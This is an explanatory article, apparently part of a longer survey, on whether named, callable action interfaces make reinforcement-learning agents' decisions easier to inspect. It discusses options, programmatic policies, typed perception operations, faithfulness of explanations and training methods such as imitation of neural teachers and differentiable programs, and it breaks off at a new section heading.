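# Programmatic action interfaces for reinforcement-learning agents: do they make decisions easier to inspect?

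## What is a programmatic action interface?

A programmatic action interface is a fixed set of named, callable operations through which an artificial agent must act. The agent calls operations such as "find the red door", "count the boxes" or "go to the surface", each with defined inputs and outputs, instead of sending raw commands such as a joystick direction or a robot's joint angle. Engineers write some of these operations as ordinary code and build others around trained neural networks. They build such interfaces partly because an agent has less to learn if it does not have to discover, for example, how to close a gripper. They also expect people to find a list of named calls easier to follow than the arithmetic of a neural network. Whether people do depends on what they want to inspect and on whether the operations do what their names suggest.

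### Reinforcement learning and the unreadable policy

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field's open problems, gives the example of a system that manages type 1 diabetes. The state covers the patient's diet, exercise and weight, the action is a dose of insulin, and the reward is positive when blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative otherwise.

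The rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Because the sum includes future rewards, a sensible action may earn nothing when the agent takes it. Understanding the action requires considering what it leads to, and this alone makes a policy harder to interpret than, say, a classifier that labels one photograph at a time.

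Neural networks make an agent's decisions even harder to inspect. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented the first deep network to learn control directly from raw pixels. For each screen image, the network estimates the return that would follow each joystick move, and the agent makes the move with the highest estimate. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and has to come up for oxygen. If the submarine rises, an engineer can see that "up" scored higher than the other moves, but no step between the pixels and the scores is labelled "oxygen" or "enemy". Printing every weight in the network would not explain the move either. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) complains that one can seldom extract a chain of reasons that a human could follow from such a system. *Interpretable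 Machine Learning* calls these policies "essentially impossible to understand or trust".

### From motor commands to named operations

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control physical machines, describes a household robot told to "put the moka pot on the stove". A policy that works with raw actions maps camera images and the instruction directly to motor commands, and the record of an attempt is a long table of joint values. Through a programmatic action interface, the same attempt might be a series of named steps: segment the pot in the image, estimate its position and orientation, choose a grasp on the handle, lift, move above the burner, lower, release. If the pot ends up on the floor, a person can start looking for the failure among these steps.

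The items in that list are of different kinds. The pot is segmented by a perception module, a pretrained model that turns raw input into labelled objects, positions or answers. Together, perception modules can supply an object-centric state, which describes the scene as a list of objects with properties instead of as pixels. Lifting may be a skill, an operation that runs for several steps under its own learned policy. Others, such as counting or comparing, are primitives, which the interface does not break down further.

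Designers disagree about how much each primitive should do. The robot-control system in *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) offers four primitives: read the task, observe the scene, execute an action, and reset. The agent has to assemble everything else from these. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test bed that offers the same robot tasks at two levels. At the high level, one call covers a whole human-designed manoeuvre. At the low level, the agent gets the constituent parts, including a solver that computes which joint angles will bring the hand to a given point. A record of high-level calls is short and reads like a recipe, while the longer low-level record shows more of what the robot did. How much a reader learns therefore depends partly on what each named operation covers.

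### Three arrangements

Papers on readable agents use the words "program", "policy" and "skill" for set-ups that leave quite different things open to the reader.

A programmatic policy is a program that chooses an agent's actions. It is usually written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language that defines which programs can be written for one kind of task. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that controls the acceleration of a simulated racing car using only two of its 29 sensors. A reader can inspect the entire rule before the car moves, but being able to read a rule doesn't guarantee understanding it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints a policy for a standard exercise in which a weak car must get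 out of a valley. The policy computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one of them 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and takes the action with the largest sum. A reader can work out the chosen action with a calculator but may not see why the weight on velocity is −30.830.

A neural selector is a network that chooses among named options, but how it chooses is not readable. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called NEXUS. In one version, which plays Seaquest, a network assigns a value to each skill, such as shooting enemies, and activates the skill with the highest value. An observer can see which skill is active at any moment. The reason for its selection stays hidden, as Emunds and colleagues point out, and so do the joystick moves within the skill, which come from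 another network. The goal of each skill is readable, because a written reward function over the objects on the screen defined it before training.

Emunds and colleagues then replaced the neural selector with a small set of rules whose conditions are mutually exclusive, so that exactly one rule accounts for each choice. This makes the selector a small programmatic policy whose actions are neural skills. They also tried a hybrid, in which the rules produce a shortlist of skills and a network picks from it. If oxygen is low and nothing else is going on, the shortlist has one entry and the rules fully explain the choice. If an enemy is also close, the rules explain why surfacing and shooting were both candidates, but there is no readable explanation for the network's choice between them.

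In the remaining arrangement, a language model writes new code for each instruction. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a model a few examples of commands paired with Python code and then gave it new commands. They compared this with earlier planners that select from a fixed set of skills. Asked to move a coke can a bit to the right, such a planner outputs "pick up coke can", "move a bit right", "place coke can", which works only if someone has already built a skill for moving things a bit to the right. The generated code grips the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and lets go. A person can check all of this before the robot moves, including the use of 0.1 for "a bit". But the model's choice of 0.1 over 0.05 came from its weights, which are as opaque as those of any other network. And because the model writes new code each time, reading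 one program carefully gives only weak evidence about the next.

Some language-model agents do not write a complete program that can be checked before they act. In *SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent that answers questions about spatial relations in images writes one block of code and looks at the result before writing the next. Other agents make one structured call per turn. Li and colleagues observe that a transcript of such calls records choices already made, whereas a stored program specifies in advance when to branch and what to repeat. These agents also do not necessarily learn by reinforcement. Liang and colleagues used a language model without further training, though Fu and colleagues train a code-writing model on rewards from a simulated environment.

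An agent's rule for choosing actions is distinct from its vocabulary of actions, and one can be readable without the other. The racing-car program has a readable rule but outputs a raw control value, while the neural version of NEXUS uses an unreadable rule to choose from a readable vocabulary. Emunds and colleagues argue for making both readable, because symbolic rules over low-level actions quickly grow too complex to read. However, this moves the detail that the rules no longer have to express into the skills, where no rule describes it.

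### Origins

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, an extended course of action with three parts: the set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Their "open-the-door" option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops when the door is open. They wanted agents to plan and learn over several time scales. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that work on such layered policies originally aimed to improve performance and generalisation, and that explanation became a goal later. In 2016 Garnelo and colleagues proposed combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning, using a neural back end to turn pixels into symbols and a symbolic front end to pick actions. They tested a simple prototype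 on a toy game of collecting crosses and avoiding circles. In 2018 Verma and colleagues published work on policies written as programs, and in 2022 researchers began using code-writing language models to control robots.

### What there is to inspect

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. A slightly different division is more useful for an agent that acts through named operations, because each operation also has internal workings to explain.

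A person may want to inspect a single decision, such as why the submarine surfaced at a particular moment. They can use the action log, which records the operations called in an episode with their inputs and results, and whatever they can read of the rule that produced the choice. Or they may want to inspect the whole policy, to find out in which states the submarine would surface and whether there are any in which it would let the oxygen run out. For that they need to be able to read the rule itself, because even a complete log covers only the states the agent visited.

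An operation can also fail when the decision to call it was right. In an illustrative scene that opens the survey by Li and colleagues, a robot correctly decides to grasp a moka pot by its handle, but its fingers close on empty air because the grasp routine aims at the centre of the pot's outline in the image instead of at the handle. Someone who reads only the sequence of calls would not see the error. Finding it requires images from just before and just after the call, as well as the code that the call runs. If the grasp were a learned skill, there would be no such code to read.

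### Simulatability and faithfulness

Interpretability research offers a more exact term for one sense of "readable". Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what the policy will do in a given state. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes the work needed to compute a single result from the size of the whole model. In a full binary decision tree ten levels deep, one decision passes through ten yes-or-no tests, but the tree contains 1,023 of them, so following one decision is much easier than understanding the whole policy. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact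 neural network. Kohler and colleagues apply the same distinction to reinforcement learning, with separate measures for computing one action and for reading the entire policy.

Named operations complicate the definition. A program that calls "find the red door" relies on a perception network whose calculations nobody will ever do by hand, so strictly speaking the program is not simulatable. People can only hope to meet a weaker standard, which is to work out what the agent does next given the values that the calls return. Whether a program is simulatable then depends largely on whether the given state is the camera image or the list of objects. Emunds and colleagues supplied their agents with the object list directly, so their experiments avoid the problem of getting that list from an image, which a real robot would have to solve.

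Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which each part has an intuitive explanation. The valley-climbing policy is simulatable but not very decomposable, because its −30.830 has no obvious intuitive meaning. The real purpose of named operations is arguably to provide decomposability.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the readable account matches what caused the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an account seems to people. In their example of a plausible but unfaithful account, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. They think this may be worse than any other outcome. They also hold that people cannot measure faithfulness by looking at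 an explanation, because they can only report whether it persuades them. Since every explanation simplifies, they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an account is faithful enough for its purpose.

Their warning about models advertised as "inherently interpretable" also applies to programmatic agents, because somebody has to verify that the label is true. Some builders of such agents accept this. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning programmatic policies, notes as a limitation that the resulting programs still need to be checked for improved interpretability.

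How much needs to be verified depends on the program's role. If the program itself controls the agent, the branch that ran caused the call that followed, so the code is an accurate account of the control flow. If researchers fitted the program to imitate a neural network that still makes the decisions, the program is faithful, at best, to the extent that it agrees with the network.

The names in a program can mislead readers even when the program controls the agent. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a robot moves left until a detector reports a banana. When asked why it stopped, the robot says that it saw a banana. The language model wrote that answer, which is only plausible on its own. The code is better evidence, because the loop ends when `detect_object("banana")` returns true. But if the detector had mistaken a yellow cup for a banana, the robot's answer would be false even though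 the log recorded the calls accurately.

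## How are named operations built from perception modules and symbolic steps?

In the banana example, the robot could stop because `detect_object("banana")` returned true. Code cannot test a camera image the way it can test that value, so builders of programmatic action interfaces first turn the image into values of a few fixed types, such as an object, a set of objects, a number or a true/false answer. They then define the other operations in terms of those types.

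### From an image to a list of objects

*Enhancing Interpretability and Interactivity in Robot Manipulation* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2022) describes a robot arm that answers questions about the objects on a table and picks them up on request. A camera supplies a colour image with depth readings. An off-the-shelf detector outlines the objects, and the system uses the depth readings to place a three-dimensional box around each one. A pretrained network converts each object's cropped image into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance, and another network proposes where the gripper should grasp the object. The output is an object-centric state, which is a numbered list of objects with a record of how each pair's boxes are positioned relative to each other.

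The objects on this list are not yet labeled "red" or "bowl". Another trained network scores how well each object's numbers match a word, and the operation converts the scores into a decision. The `filter` operation compares each object's score with the others' and applies a fixed margin, so whether a can counts as red depends partly on what else is on the table. The `relate` operation, which finds the objects behind or to the left of a given one, keeps those that score at least 0.5. Someone reading the program sees `filter` and "red", but not the margin or how narrowly the can met it.

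### Types, and the errors they catch

These are the main operations in the library, with their types:

| Operation | Takes | Returns | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scene` | nothing | set of all objects | detector |
| `filter` | set of objects, a word | set of objects | trained network |
| `query` | one object | a word, such as its colour | trained network |
| `relate` | one object, a relation | set of objects | trained network |
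| `locate` | set of objects, a position such as "leftmost" | one object | trained network |
| `and`, `or` | two sets of objects | set of objects | ordinary code |
| `count` | set of objects | whole number | ordinary code |
| `exist` | set of objects | true or false | ordinary code |
| `greater`, `less` | two whole numbers | true or false | ordinary code |
| `unique` | set containing exactly one object | that object | ordinary code |
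| `grasp` | one object | a movement of the arm | motion planner, using the proposed grip |

Each operation accepts what another returns, so a program can chain them. To answer "How many sodas are in front of the white book?", it can take the whole scene, filter it for books and then for white ones, reduce the result to a single object, find whatever is in front of that object, filter for sodas and count them.

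The types also expose some errors. In one of Tziafas and Kasaei's examples, a person asks for the soda when there are two on the table. `filter` returns a set of two, but `unique` requires a set of one, so the program stops. The system reports which step failed, the person adds a detail, and the corrected program picks up the right can. A network that maps images and instructions directly to movements would produce a grasp regardless of what was on the table.

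A type error shows where the program stopped, but the cause may be in an earlier step. For example, `unique` fails in the same way whether there are two sodas or the detector has mistaken a jar for a second soda. A wrong value of the right type causes no error, so if `filter` returns an orange can when asked for a red one, the arm grasps the orange can. Tziafas and Kasaei had to read the recorded steps to diagnose such cases. Of 39 failures in 200 simulated attempts, they traced 20 to perception, 13 to the grasp and only 5 to an incorrect program (their breakdown leaves one unassigned). Most of the failures were therefore in parts of the system that people can't check by reading the program.

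Adding a new operation takes fairly little work. For `pick_and_place` and `sort`, Tziafas and Kasaei wrote the control code and used 500 examples to retrain the component that translates instructions into programs. The retrained component produced the correct `pick_and_place` program in 98 of 100 trials, and the arm completed the task in 85. But their programming language has no loops or conditions, so it cannot express an instruction such as leaving a soda in a bowl until another object appears. The agent in *EmbodiedEvo* avoids this limit by writing ordinary Python around its four primitives, with loops, branches and functions that later programs can reuse, but a reader then has to follow the branches as well as the calls.

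### One composite operation, with values

A composite operation wraps several steps under one name. Suppose that an agent has to go to the nearest red door, and that its interface defines the target like this:

```
nearest_red_door(image):
    doors     = detect(image, "door")
    red_doors = filter_colour(doors, "red")
    distances = measure_distance(red_doors)
    return take_minimum(red_doors, distances)
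```

The camera image shows a blue door, A, about two metres away, and two red doors, B and C, further off. A full action log of the episode, with invented values, would look like this:

| Step | Operation | Input | Output | Output type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `detect` | image, "door" | A, B, C | set of objects |
| 2 | `filter_colour` | A, B, C; "red" | B, C | set of objects |
| 3 | `measure_distance` | B, C | 5.0 m, 8.2 m | list of numbers |
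| 4 | `take_minimum` | B, C; 5.0 m, 8.2 m | B | object |
| 5 | `go_to` | B | arrived | true or false |

The first four steps choose a target, and only the last, an action primitive or a learned skill, moves the agent. Step 2 explains why the agent walked past door A. If step 2 had found no red door, it would have returned an empty set, and step 4 would have failed because an empty set has no minimum. A person could then work backwards to find out whether the detector missed a door, the filter misjudged a colour or the building has no red doors.

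Suppose there is a fourth door, D, which is red and only three metres away but half hidden by a cabinet. The detector gives it a confidence of 0.12, and the interface discards anything below 0.15, so D never enters the log. The agent goes to the wrong door even though every recorded step is correct given its input. A person would need to see the camera image alongside the log to discover the error. The execution traces that Li and colleagues describe may include these images.

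The name "nearest" also doesn't specify how distance is measured. If `measure_distance` uses a straight line, door B may be five metres away through a wall but much farther by a walkable route. If the logging code records only top-level calls, the table has just two lines, showing that `nearest_red_door` returned B and `go_to` B succeeded, and it omits doors A and C.

### Pretrained models behind function names

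Early systems of this kind, called neural module networks, trained all their modules together. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) point out that modules trained this way often did not do their intended jobs. Their system, *ViperGPT*, instead uses separately pretrained models, each called through a Python function. It answers questions about images and videos. It does not act in an environment and was not trained with reinforcement learning, but its interface shows the same construction on a larger scale.

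The function `find` takes an image and a short noun phrase and uses the object detector GLIP to return a list of image patches. `verify_property` returns true or false for a question such as whether some letters are blue, using a model that scores how well a text fits an image. `compute_depth` returns the median estimated depth of a patch. `simple_query` passes a question to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, and returns text. `llm_query` does the same with the language model GPT-3 for general knowledge. Other functions are ordinary code. `exists` calls `find` and checks whether the list is empty. `distance` measures the gap between two patches in pixels, so objects that are close together in the image may be far apart in the room.

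Codex, a language model that writes code, received the names, types and descriptions of these functions, with examples of their use, but not the code inside them. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, it wrote a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. The recorded values were 8 muffins, 2 children and 4 muffins per child. A reader can check the counts against the photograph and see that the program rounds down, so nine muffins would give the same answer.

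Some programs are less informative. One of the examples in the instructions to Codex answers the question "What is in front of the horse?" with a single `simple_query` containing the whole question. According to the example's comment, the question involves a spatial relation and so should be asked directly. The program is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the system arrived at its answer. An interface with one very general operation lets the program's author skip the intermediate steps that would make the decision easy to inspect.

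Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, instead added more specific composite operations to ViperGPT's interface. One of them, `get_patch_closest_to_anchor_object`, sorts patches by their distance from a given object and returns the closest, much like steps 3 and 4 of the door example. They added these operations because language models made mistakes when writing out the steps themselves. For "the second person from the right", for instance, a generated program sorted the people from left to right and then took the second instead of the second-last.

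On a benchmark of questions about videos, the added operations raised accuracy from 11.5 to 57.6 per cent. However, a language model given only the questions and the five possible answers scored 53.3 per cent, so the gain is weaker evidence than it looks. On a test of locating objects from descriptions, the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes rose from 38.4 to 42.3 per cent.

Types also helped detect errors. If a question calls for a box and the program returns text, the system can detect the error without knowing the correct answer, and can generate a new program. When the object detector finds nothing, the system can also lower its confidence threshold and run the program again. Retrying would not help with door D, because that program runs without an error. Lowering the threshold also means that the same `find` call can accept weaker detections on some runs than on others,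 so a log needs to record the threshold for a reader to know what "found" meant.

### Facts that start and stop a skill

Learned skills also need perception to determine when they may begin and when they have finished. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) combines a symbolic planner with reinforcement learning on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb down to a key and carry it to a door. The planner's symbolic states are lists of facts, such as where the character is and whether it has the key. *SDRL* assumes a pretrained oracle, a function that takes a symbolic state and a game screen and returns true if those facts hold on that screen.

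Any two symbolic states, s before and s′ after, then define a skill:

- It may start on any screen x where F(s, x) is true.
- It stops on any screen x′ where F(s′, x′) is true.
- During training, the agent earns a bonus for the skill when it stops in this way.

The oracle therefore determines the start, the end and the reward. If it wrongly reported that the character had the key on certain screens, the agent could learn to reach those screens, and the log would list the skill as completed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the oracle could recognise that the character has picked up the key by checking whether their bounding boxes overlap. This test is reasonable in this game, but it detects that the character has touched the key, which is slightly different from having it.

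They expected progress in computer vision to make such oracles generally available. For their experiment, they wrote custom code to recognise the character, the skull, the ladders and the platforms. They also chose six locations by hand, which gave 13 possible skills, such as going from the middle platform to the lower right ladder without the key. The agent learned ten of these and used seven in its final plan. That plan is easy to follow from place to place, but it doesn't show the individual moves within each learned skill.

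### Who chooses the set, and what the choice hides

In all these systems, people decided which distinctions would get a name. Stanic and colleagues call the best set of primitives an open research question. Their work on ViperGPT also shows how much human judgement can sit outside the list of operations. The published code came with 16 hand-written example programs for the object-locating test, which contained advice such as that a description of clothing requires returning the person. With these examples, their rerun scored 60.5 per cent against the published 72.0, and without them 46.7. (They had to use a different language model because Codex was no longer available, which may explain part of the gap to the published figure.)

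They also found fallbacks in the code. If a program failed to return a box, the system returned an average box, and if a program crashed on one of the question-answering tests, the system sent the question to BLIP-2. Surís and colleagues describe their intermediate values as a fully faithful account of how the system reached its answer. That cannot be true of a fallback answer, because the displayed program did not produce it. Anyone inspecting such a system needs to know about the code around the operations as well as the operations themselves.

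The robot system in *EMERGE-Policy* (2026) has separate perception agents that send the main agent the evidence it needs to pick a target. The main agent then calls high-level actions without handling the perception pipeline. This keeps its planning record short, but anyone who wants to know why the robot reached for a particular cup also has to check the perception agents' records.

### Letting models propose and define the concepts

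Hand-picked concepts are laborious to produce and often do not carry over to a new task. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to choose the concepts. Their system, SILVA, prompts the model with a description and a picture of the environment to list the features that matter for decisions. For the Atari game Skiing, the model listed the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, the distances to the gate and the tree, and the skier's horizontal speed. It then wrote code to extract these from the screen. A small network learned to reproduce the code's output faster, and a decision tree trained by reinforcement learning picks actions from the resulting values.

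The generated code was often unusable. For Skiing, 28 per cent of the programs did not run and 14 per cent returned the same values for every image; for Boxing, the figures were 20 and 46 per cent. The researchers grouped programs with identical outputs and kept the largest group, which made up 26 per cent of the programs for Skiing and 14 per cent for Boxing. Agreement between programs is only indirect evidence that they measure what their feature names suggest. The later accuracy figures do not test this, because they compare the small network with the chosen code rather than with positions that a person had checked. People also did more than the word "automated" implies, supplying the function that divides the screen into objects by colour and outline and adapting the code for speed by hand.

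*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed list of concepts but lets the agent learn what each one means in a particular game. In Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" is useful only when the agent is on the same platform as the ladder. In Skiing, the skier has to react before reaching a flag, so "left of the flag" should cover positions further up the slope. Earlier systems required an expert to write a separate definition for each game.

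GRAIL replaces each definition with a small neural network v. Its input is the offset between two objects, scaled by the width W and height H of the screen, and its output is a degree of truth between 0 and 1:

v((x₁ − x₂)/W, (y₁ − y₂)/H)

Training on the game's reward alone could produce a concept called "left" that means "right", because nothing in the reward refers to the word. So Shindo and colleagues asked a language model to write a generic definition of each concept as code. During training, they compared the learned function v with this definition at 49 × 49 evenly spaced offsets and added a penalty for disagreement. The penalty can fade as training goes on, leaving the reward to shape the final meaning.

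In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, agents using expert definitions averaged 3,683 points. The two versions of GRAIL, which used different language models for guidance, averaged 3,540 and 3,625. Using the language models' definitions unchanged gave only 1,112 and 910, and learning without their guidance gave 1,280. Both the generic definition and the adjustment to the game seem to matter here. In the full game, the better-scoring version of GRAIL earned more points than the agent with expert definitions but reached the main goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the expert agent.

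Performance in Kangaroo improved as the learned concepts moved away from the generic definitions, but this meant a reader could no longer rely on the ordinary meaning of a concept's name. Shindo and colleagues therefore drew heat maps showing where on the screen each concept is true. Particularly when the penalty was weak, the maps revealed some clear errors that a person reading only the rules would have no reason to suspect. In some runs, "left of the ladder" was true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward.

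GRAIL automates only this part of the construction. The list of concepts and the rules that use them still come from outside the learning process. In the experiments, the object positions came from the game's memory, so the concept networks learned what "left of the ladder" should mean without any need to find the ladder in an image.

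## How does an agent learn which operation to call?

The agent still has to choose among the operations its interface defines. In Seaquest, for example, it can surface or shoot on almost every screen. The selector that makes this choice can be a neural network or a readable program, and what a person can read afterwards depends largely on the training method.

### Values for operations that last several steps

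An operation such as "go to the surface" may run for dozens of time steps, and the selector has nothing to decide until it ends. Sutton and colleagues showed that standard learning methods, which assume a new choice at every step, still work if the agent treats the whole operation as one long action. For each state s and operation o, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s,o), of the return it can expect if it calls o in s and chooses well afterwards. When the operation ends k steps later in a new state s′, the agent corrects the estimate:

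Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[R + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

Here R is the discounted reward over the k steps, and max Q(s′,o′) is the highest estimate for any operation available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose surfacing takes three steps and earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the best estimate in the new state is 2, the old estimate for surfacing is 1, and α is 0.5.

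- The discounted reward is R = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.
- The discounted value of what comes next is 0.9³ × 2 = 1.458.
- Together they make 2.268, which is 1.268 more than the old estimate.
- The new estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 1.268 = 1.634.

The agent usually calls the operation with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses at random so that it also tries the others. If shooting has an estimate of 1.5 in the same state, the agent will now surface, because 1.634 is higher. A reader can't tell from these numbers why surfacing is better. The agent would have reached the same estimate of 1.634 if surfacing had earned nothing and the best estimate in the new state had been about 3.11. When a network produces the values, as in NEXUS, a reader can't even look up the experiences behind a particular estimate.

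The update also ignores what happens inside the operation. Sutton and colleagues write that it treats each option as an "indivisible, opaque unit". If the reward of 1 had arrived on the tenth step instead of the third, the new evidence would have been about 1.08 instead of 2.27. The agent would learn to avoid a slow operation without recording what made it slow.

Sutton and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time or call ready-made operations, known as options, that walked it to a hallway. With these options it reached the goal much sooner, even in its first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent that had only the hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that could move one cell at a time. None of its options stopped at the goal, so it reached the goal only by chance while walking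 between hallways. More training would not have supplied the missing option. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the update assumes useful options already exist.

Sutton and colleagues also proposed letting the agent reconsider at every step and abandon an operation when another becomes more valuable. This can improve performance, but a log entry such as "go to the east hallway" then no longer implies that the agent got there, unless the log also records interruptions.

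### A program that imitates a neural teacher

To make the choice itself readable, Verma and colleagues searched for a program that could replace the network. Searching by reward alone is difficult because a small edit to a program can change the result abruptly. Their method therefore uses a trained network as a teacher:

1. Deep reinforcement learning produces a neural network that drives the simulated car well.
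2. A person writes a sketch, which is a template for the program. For racing, the sketch allows conditions on the sensor readings that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard formula that adds up the current error, the accumulated recent error and the change in the error, each with its own weight. The sketch leaves the conditions and the weights open.
3. The search tries programs similar to the current one, fills in their numbers, and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the teacher's on a set of recorded situations.
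4. The new program drives a lap. The researchers record what the teacher would have done in each situation that came up, and add these examples to the set.
5. The search repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 is necessary because a poor program gets the car into situations that the teacher never encounters, such as heading for a wall. Without this step, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete the race on either of two tracks. The search also failed on both tracks without the sketch. Without the teacher, it succeeded only on the easier track, with a lap time of 2:07.

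The resulting program for acceleration is three lines long. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, the program adjusts the acceleration to bring the engine speed towards 0.44 on the sensor's scale. Otherwise, it uses a target of 0.40 with the same three weights.

The full method produced slower drivers than the teacher network. On the easier track, the program averaged 1:01.56 per lap and the network 0:54.27. On the harder one, they averaged 2:38.87 and 1:49.66. But the program completed races on four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. When the researchers blocked the program's two main sensors half of the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

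The sketch probably accounts for much of the performance, since the person who wrote it already knew that PID control suits this kind of problem. The conditions may contribute less than a reader would expect. On the easier track, a program without conditions was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap, and Verma and colleagues treat differences of less than a second as equivalent performance.

Because the final program contains no neural network, people can also prove things about it. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command cannot change by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. The teacher network was too large for the verification tools of the time. Readers still can't tell from the program why its numbers have the values they do. The search chose 0.44 and a weight of 48.79 because they brought the program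 close to the teacher, and people can't read from the teacher's weights why it acts as it does.

### Searching a learned space of programs

A teacher is of little use if the best program works quite differently from the best network. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes LEAPS, a system that searches for programs using reward instead of a teacher. The programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. They can contain loops, conditions and tests such as `frontIsClear`.

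LEAPS first learns about programs in general, without any task. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and used 35,000 of them for training. One network compresses each program into a list of numbers, and another turns the list back into a program. Training rewards the networks for preserving both a program's text and its behaviour. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" are written differently but do the same thing, so they should have similar lists of numbers. In the resulting space, nearby points tend to stand for programs that behave alike.

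For each task, LEAPS samples points from this space, converts them into programs, runs them and records their rewards. It then samples more points near the ones that scored best, and repeats the process. On a stair-climbing task, LEAPS scored a perfect 1.00 with this search, while taking the best of 64 random points scored 0.18.

LEAPS matched or beat neural policies on five of six tasks, although it scored only 0.18 on one of the five, house cleaning. On the sixth, where the robot had to collect a marker from every cell of the grid, LEAPS scored 0.45 and a neural policy scored 0.90. LEAPS did worse because a good program for this task is longer and more complex than most of the random programs in the training set. Loops helped the programs transfer to larger grids. When Trivedi and colleagues enlarged the stair-climbing and maze grids to 100 × 100 cells, the programs still scored 1.00 on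 both, while the neural policies scored between 0 and 0.04.

After training, the program runs without either network, and a person can read all of it. The search that produced it is much harder to interpret. A point in the learned space has no meaning to a reader, so a record of the search shows only that this program earned more reward than the others LEAPS tried, not why it contains a particular test or loop. The experiments also avoid unreliable perception, because the simulator always returns the correct value for `frontIsClear`.

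### Programs that blend their branches

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments to their weights, each in the direction that improves the result. Programs don't normally allow this, because an `if` statement either takes a branch or doesn't. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, replaced the switch with a blend. They interpret "if B then C else E" as

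σ(B) × C + (1 − σ(B)) × E

where σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If B comes to 1, then σ(B) is about 0.73, so the output is 73 per cent C and 27 per cent E.

The system treats the structure of the program in the same way. Wherever the program could either finish with an action or continue with another condition, the system keeps both possibilities and gives each a weight. Training alternates between adjusting the numbers inside the candidate programs and adjusting the weights on their structures. At the end, the system keeps the structure with the highest weights and trains its numbers further.

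One of their programs controls a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with three possible goals. Its operations are four skills, which are pretrained networks for walking up, down, left and right. The learned program has three branches:

- Branch 1 combines 95 per cent "up" with 5 per cent "left".
- Branch 2 combines 95 per cent "left" with 5 per cent "right".
- Branch 3 combines 87 per cent "right" with 13 per cent "down".

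For a goal on the right, branch 1 dominates in the first part of the maze and branch 3 later, so the robot curves upwards and then right. A reader can follow this plan, but the individual decisions are less clear. If branch 1 has a weight of 73 per cent and branch 3 has 27 per cent, the command to the robot's joints is about 69 per cent "up" and 23 per cent "right", with small contributions from the other two skills. An action log with one call per step would therefore be misleading, and it would need to list all four skills with their weights. The skills themselves remain unreadable networks, and the conditions are hard to picture because each combines six quantities. Qiu and Zhu drew maps to show where each branch is active.

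Their results support learning without a teacher. A program trained this way left the robot, on average, at 10 per cent of its initial distance from the goal. A neural selector using the same skills left it at 11 per cent, and a program trained to imitate that selector left it at 33 per cent. The vocabulary made a bigger difference, since a program that had to compute joint commands directly, without the walking skills, left the robot at 87 per cent.

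### Why a discrete program can perform worse

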